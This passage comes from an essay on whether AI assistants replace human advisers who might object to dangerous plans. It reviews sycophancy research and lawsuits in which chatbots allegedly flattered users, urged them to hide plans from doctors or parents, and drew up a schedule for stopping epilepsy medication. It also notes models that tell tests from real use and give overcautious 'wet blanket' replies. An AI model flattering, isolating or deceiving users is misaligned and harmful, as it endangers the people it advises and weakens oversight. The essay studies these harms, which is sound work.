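The experiments therefore support a modest version of the second premise, in which assistants, especially flattering ones, make people somewhat more willing to go without human advice. Some assistant users told Gallup that they do go without a doctor's advice. There is no comparable evidence on whether people stop consulting partners and friends, and the one measure of social time did not change.

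### What users mention to Claude

Conversation records may avoid the problem of people's faulty memories. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Limiting the sample to unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. In 22% of cases, people mentioned they had also sought support elsewhere.

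Some of the other 78% may also have consulted someone else. People who want help with a decision have little reason to list everyone they have already talked to, and they may talk to others after the transcript ends. The true share who consult others is therefore probably higher than 22%. But Anthropic's count includes digital sources as well as family, friends and professionals, and reading a website about fasting doesn't give anyone a chance to object. Even a user who mentions consulting his brother might have asked his wife too if he hadn't used Claude.

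Some users told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. These comments are direct evidence that Claude was not replacing a professional consultation for some people, but few users give their reasons for coming.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes to interview users after they receive guidance. Interviews could establish whom users told afterwards and what they decided, but users could still only guess whom they would have told if they hadn't used Claude, as the people Gallup asked about their doctors had to guess.

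## Whether assistants object less often than people do

The argument's third premise is that assistants stop fewer bad plans than the people they replace. Whether this is true depends partly on how often assistants and people object. Researchers have mostly studied objections indirectly, by counting how often assistants approve of what users have done or plan to do.

### Eleven models and a Reddit forum

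For their *Science* study of social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three kinds of text: requests for personal advice, posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and single statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The study used 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer.

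For the Reddit posts, the models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. For the other texts, another AI model sorted the replies into four groups: explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval (such as answering the question without commenting on the action) and no position. The researchers excluded the last two groups and calculated how many of the remaining replies approved.

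| Text | Models that approved, on average | People who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers blamed the writer | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts | 47% | No comparison |

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure is the average of the percentage-point gaps in the first two rows. On requests for advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

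The 0% in the second row follows from how the researchers chose the posts. Another human reader who sometimes disagreed with the forum would also score above zero. The test left out posts in which readers had sided with the writer, so it could not show whether the models were sometimes harsher than people.

Explicit disapproval matters more than approval for informal vetoes, and it was rare. The typical model took an explicit side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, and in 1,432 of its 6,560 replies to statements about harmful acts. Combined with the average approval rates, these figures imply that models explicitly disapproved in roughly 4% of replies to the requests and 12% of replies to the statements. Most replies took no explicit side, but they may still encourage the user. When Cheng and colleagues tried out "neutral" replies, people often took them as approval.

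*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, measured subtler ways of avoiding an objection. Models avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 21% of human replies. They also accepted the user's framing of the problem 88% of the time, compared with 60% for humans. If the man with the blood pressure tablets asks how much salt he needs during a ten-day fast, a reply that accepts his framing will discuss salt without asking why he is fasting.

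### What an objection changes

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how approval affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

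After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

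None of the participants talked to a neutral assistant or went without a reply, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In either case, an adviser who objects leaves people more willing to back down than one who approves. But the experiments measured what people said they would do about past quarrels, not whether they dropped a plan.

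One of the experiments also tested whether an objection has less influence when it comes from an AI. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant's objection may therefore influence people about as much as the same words from a stranger.

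### Whether Reddit is a fair comparison

According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the human replies to requests for advice were top-voted Reddit comments and answers from professional columnists. The main criticism of the comparison, made by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, is that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where the norm is to be argumentative. Commenters and columnists also write for an audience and don't have to see the person they criticise afterwards. If they are harsher than most friends, the study exaggerates how much criticism someone loses by asking an assistant instead of a friend.

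Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar point in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, writing, "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues explain that they wanted to compare assistants with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, because users often see AI as neutral. Their findings also held when they checked them against the judgments of paid online workers. But they call it "an open question" whether people closer to the advice-seeker would differ more or less from AI. That comparison matters most for the third premise, because a wife has a stake in nearly everything her husband plans.

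The *ELEPHANT* study included a test that depends less on how strict Reddit is. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the writer and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. They asked each model about the two versions separately. On average, models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. A lenient judge with consistent standards would still have to blame someone in most of these disputes, so leniency alone can't explain the result. However, the researchers did not give the paired stories to people. Two friends who each hear a different side of a quarrel may also each take the side they heard.

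### Live human advisers

Maier and colleagues had people and an AI advise on the same decision instead of relying on Reddit. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some to discuss it with another participant, and some to decide without advice. They gave the human and AI advisers similar instructions, and told everyone truthfully whether they would chat with a person or an AI. They classified the conversations using Cheng and colleagues' categories, this time counting implicit as well as explicit approval.

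| | AI advisers | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% |
| Stayed neutral or off the subject | 13% | 50% |
| Challenged it outright | 0% | 3% |
| Suggested an amount to donate | 64% | 33% |
| Average length of their side of the chat | 525 words | 65 words |
| Average donation afterwards | £25.80 | £28.30 |

The AI was clearly more approving, even without Reddit in the comparison. It wrote eight times as much as the people did, which gave it more chances to say something encouraging and may explain part of the gap. But the people were hardly more willing to object, and mostly stayed neutral where the AI approved.

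This weakens the third premise, which assumes that a flattering assistant replaces a candid friend who would have objected. If the friend would have said "up to you", the user loses few objections by asking an assistant instead. The switch could still do some harm, because approval may remove doubts that a noncommittal answer would leave intact. In this experiment, though, the extra approval had no detectable effect on behaviour. People who received no advice would have donated £30.40 on average, which did not differ significantly from the average in either group that received advice. Each average was uncertain by about £4 either way, so the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

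The experiment also gave advisers little to object to, since keeping £70 of a lottery prize harms nobody and challenging it risks seeming rude. The same people might have objected much more often to a ten-day fast without a doctor, so the experiment is better evidence of how readily advisers approve than of how often they would oppose a dangerous plan.

The human advisers were also strangers who chatted anonymously for about five minutes, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The results for donations and most other measures stayed the same when the analysis included only those who did. But the advisers would not be affected by the person's decision, and they did not know whether the person was usually generous, short of money or likely to regret it.

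The AI's advice also seems to have adapted to the user. When the researchers asked the model how it would split the money itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 human advisers suggested. A developer who tested only the model's own answers would have expected it to push people to donate far more than it did. Similarly, an assistant that calls unsupervised fasting dangerous in a safety test might say so less firmly to a man who has said how much he is looking forward to it.

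### When people advise as the listener would like

People adapt their advice to the listener too. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, had participants advise a partner who was betting on property prices. Participants saw a photo of a property and a price, and judged whether the real price was higher or lower. They first advised on 66 properties without knowing what their partner thought, then again after seeing their partner's opinion on most of them. The partner was fictional, and the researchers had programmed half of the opinions shown to contradict the participant's original advice.

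Advisers moved towards their partner's opinion, even when the partner was wrong. In the first experiment, advisers believed their bonus depended on how highly the partner rated their advice. When the partner was wrong, the odds that advisers reversed their advice were 3.9 times as high after the partner disagreed with it as after the partner agreed. In the second experiment, the researchers paid advisers for accuracy, which gave them a reason to hold firm. The effect shrank but remained, with a ratio of 2.3.

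To test whether advisers had simply lost confidence in their own judgment, the researchers had participants in the second experiment advise a third time and told some of them that they had a new partner. These participants were less likely to stick with the advice they had changed to suit their old partner, so at least part of the change seems to have been an attempt to get along with a particular person.

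In two further experiments, advisers learned immediately whether their partner had accepted each piece of advice, and they gradually shifted their advice towards what the partner tended to accept. Developers train assistants in a partly similar way, by rewarding replies that users rate highly. Meng calls AI sycophancy a "predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". A brother who has spent forty years learning which remarks start an argument has also been shaped by feedback, but from one person rather than many users.

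Luo and colleagues' participants were mostly students in their early twenties advising someone they had just met. Closeness could change the results in either direction, because a wife has more reason than a stranger both to keep the peace and to stop her husband from hurting himself. If severe danger makes her more likely to speak up, as the Dyadic Health Influence Model predicts, relatives may flatter as much as assistants do on small matters but object much more on serious ones. None of these studies tested whether relatives respond this way.

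### How often Claude flatters

Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of requests for personal guidance also measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but the rate was much higher for two subjects, relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

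This 9% and the 87% in Cheng and colleagues' study measure different things. The 87% includes deserved approval, since many people who ask for advice are planning something sensible. Anthropic counted only excessive agreement, such as telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used another version of Claude as the grader, though staff manually checked a small number of the results.

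Neither figure measures how often an assistant objects to bad plans. Suppose 10% of conversations involve a bad plan, and Claude flatters the user in nearly all of those conversations but almost none of the others. Its overall sycophancy rate would be about 9%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. If the same rate were spread evenly across conversations, Claude would respond candidly to about nine bad plans in ten.

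Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects, which may help explain why relationships had a higher rate of sycophancy. Someone determined to go ahead with a bad plan is presumably among those most likely to argue. The scripted patients in *TAF-MED* also got more unsafe guidance by asking follow-up questions.

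### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, so their results apply to assistants that companies have since replaced. Anthropic used the patterns it had found in relationship conversations to train its next models. On a test of relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

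Anthropic made the test hard by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered the user, as if the new model had written the earlier replies itself. The halving therefore applies to conversations that already contained flattery, and does not mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

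Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also raises concerns earlier in a conversation about the purpose of a potentially harmful request, for example by asking what something is for before starting work, much as a pharmacist asks who a medicine is for. However, the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a model that can recognise a test might be franker in tests than with ordinary users.

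*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 models from 17 companies with the same 60 opening messages. Each message asked for help with a decision and mentioned which way the user was leaning. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the one in the paper's main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The paper found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time. Claude's improvement therefore does not show that assistants in general have become candid.

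### Whether people act on the advice

An assistant's objection stops a plan only if the user acts on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of whether people do what an assistant advises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people, chosen to match the British population. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

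In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, whose advice may have been as minor as trying a new walking route. Some people probably said yes out of politeness or counted something they would have done anyway. The trial had no human advisers, so it cannot show whether people follow an assistant's advice more or less often than a friend's.

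More than 60% of people said they had followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Giving the assistant personal information about the user raised the overall share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

However, most of this advice probably encouraged people to do something, such as exercise more or talk to a manager, whereas heeding a veto means giving up something they want. A man may take a daily walk at an assistant's suggestion but ignore its warning about fasting, because the walk doesn't interfere with his plans and heeding the warning would.

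Even so, we can use the trial to estimate roughly how often an assistant stops a bad plan. Suppose a user tells an assistant about all his bad plans and drops 60% of the ones it objects to. If it objects to 12% of them, as the typical 2025 model did with statements about harmful acts, it stops about 7%. That is slightly less than the 10% stopped by the hypothetical sycophantic assistant in the break-even calculation. To match the candid assistant's 40%, it would have to object to two-thirds of his bad plans.

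The 12% may be too low for a real conversation, because the models in that test saw only a short statement with no context, and some warnings may not have counted as explicit disapproval. The 60% may be too high, because many people in the hobby group also said they had followed the advice. If users gave way to only 30% of objections, even an assistant that objected to every bad plan would stop fewer of them than the candid one.

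### When the assistant is the more cautious adviser

A sycophantic assistant can still make people's decisions more moderate. The main experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest a portfolio, where the stock market was heading and how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an ordinary AI model, chat with a more sycophantic version, or decide without a chat.

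The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not chatted. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected AI advice to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version did not push them apart either, but it brought them together less than the ordinary model did.

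The researchers' explanation is that users learn something from a biased adviser if they expect the bias and allow for it. A man who knows that his assistant praises everything may pay attention when it mentions stroke. In line with this, choices moved closer together when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. Choices also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often, perhaps because the frequent users had learned to discount its praise.

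This comparison is most relevant to new disclosure, because the alternative to the AI was no adviser. It suggests that someone who would have told nobody about a risky investment may be better off asking even a somewhat flattering assistant. It doesn't show that the assistant would be more cautious than a brother who thinks the investment is foolish. Participants had also only just read about the decisions, which were exercises, so they had less reason to defend their first leanings than a man who has been looking forward to a fast for weeks.

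Users may not think less of an assistant for disagreeing. In the same experiment, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People did prefer the approving assistant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the alternative told them they were in the wrong. People may like some approval without wanting as much as possible.

The reasons behind an objection also seem to matter. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the values a person had ranked higher in a questionnaire but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. For example, it might tell someone devoted to their family to take a promotion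 because the money would help their children. An assistant might therefore be more likely to persuade the man planning a fast by talking about the health he hopes to gain than by telling him to respect medical authority. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and people may choose an adviser without giving way to its objections.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute". Making it object to the right plans is harder. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that objects to cold-water swimming as strongly as to a ten-day fast would stop more good plans along with the bad ones, and its users might learn to ignore its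 warnings about both.

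## What people can do that an assistant cannot

Even an assistant that objected to every bad plan and no good ones could only give advice. The wife of the man with the blood pressure tablets has other ways to stop him. She remembers how his last diet ended, can ring his brother for the other side of a story, and sees him go pale on the stairs. She can also ask again next week, refuse to drive him to the cottage, or tell his sister. If these powers stop plans that advice can't, people may stop more bad plans than an assistant does, even if its advice is better.

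Several people who came to harm after consulting ChatGPT about a decision had relatives, doctors or friends who could have done some of these things. Whether each case shows displacement depends on who else knew about the decision, who would probably have objected, and whether ChatGPT took that person's place. Some of these cases are lawsuits, and the plaintiffs would have to prove their allegations at trial.

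### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. According to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he arrived at an emergency department hallucinating and claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him.

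It is unclear whether anyone else knew what he was putting on his food. A doctor or pharmacist would almost certainly have objected, but a wife or brother might have known no more about bromide than he did. He may never have thought of asking a person about salt, in which case ChatGPT took the place of a search engine. The case is good evidence that people act on dangerous ideas after consulting an assistant, but weak evidence that the assistant replaced a person who would have objected.

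The doctors in one bromide toxicity case could not verify what ChatGPT had told the patient, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it was working to reduce the risks of its services and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

### A pastor whose congregation objected

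Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in California in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his account. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced him to break off a sermon, and he spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner at home. He alleges that during those weeks ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder and assured him that resting in the chair was the right treatment. On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors concluded that lack of movement had caused them.

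In this case, other people knew and did object. Winters told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. It allegedly replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand. His wife, a registered nurse, was in the house. When he wrote that he had been unable to explain his condition to her, ChatGPT told him this made "perfect sense". The day after the clots, he wrote that she was going to make him attend a rehabilitation programme. ChatGPT allegedly called her advice "pressure" and suggested it might not be safe for him.

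If Winters's account is accurate, the church members heard about his decision and objected, so ChatGPT did not replace them as listeners. It gave him an approval that he could use to counter their objections. A survey that asked whether he had also talked to other people would have counted ChatGPT as an addition to those conversations. ChatGPT came closer to displacing his wife, since he allegedly explained things to it that he had not managed to explain to her. But he was already finding it hard to talk to her when ChatGPT excused him from trying.

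Professionals had given him little reason to think the hospital would help. Church staff called an emergency crew to the service, and the crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. His hospital doctors later thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizzy spells, so the crew may have missed the clots too.

### A woman with epilepsy and her neurologist

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. A drug had reduced her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 she learned that Amazon was cutting her job, and she had until mid-February to find another or lose her right to stay in the United States. She feared the drug was affecting her speech in interviews, and in January she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. Her parents allege that it drew up a schedule that took her off the drug completely within weeks. She died on 12 February 2026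 of what the medical examiner called sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said that with her history he would not have considered even reducing her epilepsy medication (凤凰网, *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死*, 2026). Her parents allege that ChatGPT at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026).

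Months earlier, Poolos had asked why she wanted an unusually small dose of a different medicine. She pasted his question into ChatGPT, which allegedly advised her to accept his prescription and privately take less. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), describes this exchange.

Of the three medical cases, this one fits displacement best. A patient who wants less of a drug would ordinarily ask the prescribing doctor, but ChatGPT allegedly gave Wan a plan, encouragement and a reason to keep quiet about it. She might still have cut down without help. She had a deadline and had told ChatGPT that she did not trust doctors, and patients skipped tablets without telling their doctors long before chatbots existed.

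OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that the model she used, GPT-4o, was no longer in the consumer app, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. Much of this reply would also apply to Winters's case, because he had used the same model.

### Suicidal users and their families

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt, according to Fortune (2025). In late March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you," as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

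The boy's parents would plainly have tried to stop him, and he seems to have been thinking of letting them. This is the strongest evidence of displacement among the cases because his own message describes the alternative he was considering. In the others, the alternative to ChatGPT is a guess. It is still unknown whether he would have left the sign, and whether his family could have kept him safe afterwards.

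On the day the parents filed their suit, OpenAI published a post saying that its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). *Parents sue OpenAI over ChatGPT’s role in son’s suicide* quotes the company's acknowledgment that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters for displacement because the people who rely on an assistant most have the longest conversations.

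Laura Reiley wrote a newspaper essay in 2025 about the suicide of her 29-year-old daughter, who had used ChatGPT with a prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that Reiley considers what part Harry played and asks whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm. If her daughter would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot gave her a new place to confide but could only reply. If she would otherwise have told her mother or a human therapist more, it displaced someone who could have stepped in. A parent in Reiley's position can't easily find out which is true.

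Telling an assistant something one would otherwise have told no one can also be dangerous. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose say he asked ChatGPT questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere. Even when someone would never have asked a friend or doctor, fear of asking can hold them back, and an adviser that removes that fear may remove a check without displacing anyone. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that the student had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it is no substitute for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

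### How much the cases can establish

If the allegations are accurate, these cases show that an assistant can receive a plan that a doctor would have opposed, help with it, and encourage the user to keep it from people who might object. Chat logs make the evidence stronger than memory alone would. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, whereas the doctors in the bromide case had none to read. But the messages lawyers choose to quote can mislead.

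The cases can't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample. In November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven suits with the Social Media Victims Law Center, alleging that GPT-4o had isolated people from their human relationships. Both groups represent Winters, and Tech Justice Law Project also represents the Raine family. The claim of isolation recurs across the suits, perhaps partly because of what these lawyers look for in a client. Raine, Winters and Wan also used GPT-4o, so their cases reveal little about the assistants people use now.

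A case also cannot show what would have happened without the assistant. Wan might have died even if she had talked to Poolos, since she had already received his advice on another medicine and allegedly worked around it. To estimate the effect of ChatGPT, researchers would need to compare many similar patients who did and didn't use it, including those who came to no harm.

Disasters an assistant averts rarely reach court. A woman who goes to hospital because ChatGPT told her to has nobody to sue, and her doctors have little reason to publish her case. Suppose an assistant sent 1,000 people to hospital in time and talked ten others out of going. Some of the ten would contact lawyers, while the 1,000 would leave little public record beyond a few grateful posts.

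Winters's complaint includes one piece of good advice from ChatGPT. In October 2024 he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and that it was important to consult a healthcare provider. Few people would have read that reply if he had stayed well afterwards. There is no sign that it averted anything serious, but case evidence normally misses warnings like this. Some of the people who told Gallup that AI had helped them identify health problems earlier may have received similar warnings, though they could be mistaken about the benefit, just as Wan's parents could be mistaken about what would have saved her.

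If someone dies after a private conversation with an AI assistant and nobody checks their phone, the death will not be recorded as involving AI.

### What an assistant can find out

Assistants now have much of the first power, **knowing the person's history**. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to draw on past conversations even when the user hadn't asked it to remember anything. Winters uploaded X-rays and lab results. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so ChatGPT may have had a fuller record of her worries than anyone she knew.

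An assistant lacks the history that a user never types. The man's wife knows that he has announced two miracle cures before, and she remembers, though he doesn't, that he fainted on holiday after skipping lunch. She can bring this up even when he would prefer that she didn't, whereas he can delete an assistant's memory or open a chat that doesn't use it.

Knowing more about a person also doesn't make an adviser more cautious. Winters alleges that ChatGPT drew on his Bible studies to phrase medical reassurance like a sermon, which made him trust it more. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the assistant personal information slightly raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice. This greater influence is useful when the assistant objects to a bad plan, but it does harm if the assistant approves.

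**Hearing more than one side** is harder for an assistant, because the user normally decides what it is told. The *ELEPHANT* study found that models often told both parties to the same dispute that they were not in the wrong. In a more extreme case, the estate of a Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her. She never used ChatGPT and did not know it was telling him she was a threat, according to the lawsuit as quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025). A friend who heard the same fears might have phoned her, or known her well enough to doubt them.

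Users can tell an assistant what other people think. Wan pasted in a question from her neurologist, Poolos, and Winters told ChatGPT what his church members had said. But the objectors could not see ChatGPT's replies or respond to them. If Poolos had been part of the conversation, he could have explained why the advice was dangerous.

To **see the person**, an assistant relies on photographs, video and sound that the user chooses to share. In June 2025 Winters lay on the floor, too dizzy to stand, and sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner. He alleges that it gave him step-by-step directions back to it and did not tell him to get medical help. A better model might have recognised an emergency from the same photograph, so this apparent failure seems easier to fix than most.

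People who share a room with someone can notice that he has a problem before he decides that he has one. The church staff saw Winters stop preaching and called for help at once. Wan was on the phone with her father in early February when the line went silent for at least two minutes, probably because she was having a seizure. The two talked regularly, and this call had become heated, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Even from another continent, her father noticed something she had not planned to tell him. The next day she described the silence to ChatGPT and asked whether she would be all right, and it told her not to worry too much about her health.

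It is unclear whether her father knew she was cutting down her medicine. If he didn't, he had the warning sign but not the explanation, while ChatGPT had both.

### What an assistant can do about it

An assistant can **ask again next week** if the user sets a reminder or allows it to send messages. The man planning a fast could ask it to check on Sunday whether he has booked a doctor's appointment. But he can switch off the reminder more easily than he can stop a brother from asking.

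Repeated calls can make the brother much more likely to change the man's mind. If each call had an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so, four weekly calls would succeed about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). In practice, later calls would probably achieve less, because a man who has brushed off three calls is likely to brush off the fourth, and he may stop answering if the calls feel like pressure.

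An assistant can be persistent and still push in the wrong direction. ChatGPT had more chances to stop Wan than any friend could have had, because she raised concerns about reducing her medicine at least 158 times, according to the New York Times's analysis of her logs. It sometimes told her to talk to doctors and trust them, but mostly it didn't. In her last days it allegedly told her to keep going even if the day was hard. Winters similarly describes ChatGPT offering new plans and exercises as he went along.

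An assistant is also less likely than a relative to act when someone stops replying. If it only waits for the next message, it can't distinguish a user who has changed her mind from one who is lying ill on the floor. Wan sent her last message late on 11 February. When her parents, in China, could not reach her for two days, they became alarmed and asked a friend to go into her home, but it was too late.

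Assistants can **refuse practical help** with anything they would otherwise do themselves. An assistant might decline to write the man's fasting schedule or order his hawthorn, and such refusals matter more as people hand over more tasks. For Wan, the practical help was the schedule. Without one, she might have gone to her doctor, worked out her own or kept taking the drug. Poolos controlled her prescription but could not make her take the tablets. Controlling access to a drug gives a doctor little power over someone who plans to stop taking it, so the assistant may have had more to withhold than the doctor did.

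A user refused by one assistant can take the same request to another in a minute, or reword it, as the patients in *TAF-MED* did. The man can't get around his brother's refusal so easily, because his brother has the only cottage on offer. He also wants to keep his brother's good opinion, and he can't readily replace it with someone else's. If every major assistant refused the same request, the refusal would be much harder to avoid than one pharmacist's, but it would also stop everyone with a good reason for asking.

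Of the things people can do, assistants are least able to **tell someone else**. Church staff called an emergency crew for Winters, and Wan's parents sent a friend, without Winters or Wan having to arrange it. A company could build an alert to a parent or a trusted contact, but an ordinary assistant can't call a user's sister and has no standing in the family. When a user refuses to tell anyone, the assistant can only keep trying to persuade him.

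Raine's parents allege a failure worse than ChatGPT's inability to intervene. They were nearby and could have acted if they had known, and their son had thought of a way to let them know. Even an assistant that could not contact anyone could have encouraged him to let them know. This would have required no alert system, and would have put the decision in front of people who had the powers ChatGPT lacked.

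## When it is better that nobody else can object

The argument's fourth premise is that the gains from private advice do not make up for the lost vetoes. This premise is weakest for people who have nobody suitable to tell, or whose family would object for bad reasons.

The case for privacy is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society can practise a tyranny "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression". Its penalties are usually milder than the law's, but it leaves fewer means of escape and reaches further into the details of life. A man may be able to break an unjust law in secret at home, but he often lives with the people whose disapproval he fears.

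Mill wanted people to involve themselves in each other's choices. If someone's conduct affects only himself, others may reason with him, persuade him or plead with him, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for going ahead. By this standard, the wife of the man with the blood pressure tablets may tell him every evening that his fast is dangerous, but she may not punish him for it. She could reply that a stroke would affect her too, because she would have to nurse him, and Mill allows interference to prevent harm to others. Many risky plans are open to the same dispute.

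Someone who asks a relative for advice can't limit the relative to persuasion. An assistant has roughly the powers Mill approved of, since it can argue with the user but can't punish them for ignoring it. It is therefore less able than a relative to stop a bad plan, but safer to consult about a good plan that the user's family would hate.

### People with nobody suitable to ask

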